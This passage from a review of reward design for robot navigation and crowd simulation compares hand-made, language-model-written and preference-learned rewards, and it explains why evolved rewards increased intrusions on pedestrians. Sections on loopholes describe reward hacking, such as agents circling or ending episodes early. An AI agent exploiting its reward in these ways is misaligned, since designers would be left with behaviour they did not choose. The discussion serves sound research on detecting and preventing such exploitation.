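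The table compares the winning reward with the hand-designed reward of an existing robot controller. In the varied scenes, pedestrians differed in size and speed and sometimes changed their goals.

| | Hand-made, varied | EvoNav, varied | Hand-made, fixed | EvoNav, fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the goal | 89.4% | 93.2% | 94.0% | 95.6% |
| Collided | 7.9% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
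| Time spent intruding | 4.2% | 7.7% | 3.1% | 8.9% |
| Average closest distance | 0.44 m | 0.42 m | 0.43 m | 0.40 m |

Success rose and collisions fell, but the robot intruded on people's predicted positions about two to three times as much. The paper lists intrusion and distance as secondary measures, and the search evidently gave them less weight. Zhao and colleagues also found that the evolved rewards penalized straying from the direct path, which may have contributed by discouraging the robot from keeping more distance from people. Many designers would accept more intrusions in exchange for fewer collisions, but they would want to make that choice themselves.

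The final test used the same measures that had guided the search, so it can't show whether the robot's movement improved in other ways. Automated search also doesn't always beat a hand-made reward. Eureka, an earlier method that also uses a language model to write rewards, succeeded 86.7% of the time in the varied scenes, compared with 89.4% for the hand-made reward.

### Crowds that don't maximise a reward

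In *CrowdVLA*, Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2026) retrain a model that can already process images and text, instead of using reinforcement learning. Given a view of the scene from behind an agent, the model picks the agent's next movement from 64 options. Each option is a 0.8-second piece of walking from recordings of real pedestrians. Because agents only follow these pieces, they are unlikely to tremble from one time step to the next.

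The model learned from 15,635 examples of what recorded people did next, and from 359,473 questions about what would happen if an agent did something else. To write the questions, a program simulated alternative movements and checked whether they led to a collision, a detour or a step into a forbidden area such as a road. The model learned to pick the acceptable movements and to predict their results.

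An agent in this crowd doesn't collect reward over an episode, so it gains nothing by circling or ending the episode early. But the questions still contain the designers' criteria. The designers decided what counts as too close or as a detour, and they marked the forbidden areas for each scene. These criteria had a large effect in a hallway test, where agents trained without the questions reached their goals 88.9% of the time and had a 27.8% violation rate for forbidden areas, compared with 100% and 0.2% for agents trained with the questions.

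Hwang and colleagues also compared their crowd with one from *CCP* (Panayiotou, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2022), a reinforcement-learning simulator with adjustable reward weights. In two scenes based on real places, 100% and 99% of their agents reached their goals, compared with 98% and 79% of CCP's. Their agents also entered forbidden areas less often, partly because CCP's agents sense obstacles and neighbours but can't tell a pavement from a road.

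Agents trained to imitate people fail in other ways. They mistook glass for open space, and their fixed set of movements may be too coarse for fine adjustments. These are errors of perception and control, not reward hacking, so changing a reward wouldn't fix them.

### Loopholes in a learned reward

Practically every crowd reward is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, and learning the reward from 1,500 comparisons doesn't change that. Wang and colleagues write that learning from preferences avoids reward exploitation, but the theory gives no reason to expect this.

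Raters have one advantage over designers in that they can reject a loophole without understanding it. A designer who sees a robot circling has to work out which reward term caused it and how to change the formula, while a rater only has to say that the other clip looks better. Wang and colleagues' method adds the robot's new attempts to the stored material, so raters can judge tricks the robot discovers during training, but only until they make their last comparison.

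Learned rewards are least reliable where data are scarce, and crowd recordings often contain little data on the situations where hand-designed rewards fail, such as bottlenecks. Xu and Karamouzas kept 300 of the 434 people in their recording, removing those who stood still or sauntered because their paths would not help agents learn to navigate. Charalambous and colleagues' recordings contained no bottlenecks. Neither reward is based on much data about how people wait at a narrow gap. Under Charalambous and colleagues' reward, waiting and looping could both differ so much from the recordings that they earn almost nothing, so other factors would determine which one agents learn.

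A faulty learned reward is also harder to diagnose, because the designer can't find the fault by reading it. The network that Wang and colleagues trained has more than 70,000 adjustable numbers, and no single one of them is the collision penalty. But the designer can still calculate the reward the network gives to any path, so the repaired-path test and the comparison between crashing halfway and staying put still work. These checks matter more for a learned reward than for a hand-designed one.

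### The case for terms set by hand

All these methods still leave the designer with choices to make, as the table shows.

| Method | Source of the judgement | What the designer still chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,500 comparisons by ten raters | Which clips raters see and how long they are |
| Chen and colleagues | Ranked rules | The rules, their order and the label values |
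| Xu and Karamouzas | 300 recorded pedestrians | Arrival, collision and velocity terms, and all weights |
| Charalambous and colleagues | Recordings of 8 to 148 people | The 36 numbers that describe a situation |
| Zhao and colleagues | A language model | The first-stage rule and the list of measures |
| Hwang and colleagues | Recordings and simulated outcomes | What counts as a detour, too close or forbidden |

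If a learned reward still leaves some choices to the designer, there is a good argument for making them in a hand-designed reward, where everyone can see them. A hand-designed reward also takes less human effort. The 1,500 comparisons in Wang and colleagues' study involved about 12.5 hours of clips, while changing a weight takes seconds, although the agents then have to retrain.

In CCP, users can change the reward weights without retraining, because the policy receives the weights as part of its observation and learns to behave suitably for many settings. A user can then make one agent hurry and another dawdle while the simulation runs. To get a similar effect from recordings, Charalambous and colleagues would first have to pick out the paths of people who behave in each way. But they also point out that it would be very difficult to find weights for every agent that reproduce a real crowd,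 and that the right weights would probably change over time.

Separate terms also make experiments easier than they are with a preference network, which has no individual terms to remove. Zhou and colleagues, for example, could add a curvature penalty to an existing reward and train the robot with and without it.

Readable rewards contain mistakes too, but people can find them. The starting code printed in *EvoNav* is supposed to reward progress towards the goal, but it actually doubles the robot's previous distance from its starting point, minus the length of its last step. A robot standing still 5 metres from its start would earn 10 at every step, the same as for reaching its goal. The code also counts a collision when the robot crosses a place that any pedestrian visits, even at a different time. Zhao and colleagues may have run a different version, since their text describes a term for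 distance to the goal. Anyone who reads the printed code can spot both faults in a few minutes, whereas in a neural network they would show up only as strange behaviour.

People's judgements can also help without replacing the reward. *Learning Crowd Motion Dynamics with Crowds* (2024) describes a reinforcement-learning simulator in which online votes help choose the policy's settings. A statistical method uses the votes so far to decide which settings to try next. A designer could choose reward weights in the same way and still be able to interpret the reward. But votes on weights can't repair a faulty term. The comfortable-speed term, for example, doesn't penalise agents for circling, whatever its weight.
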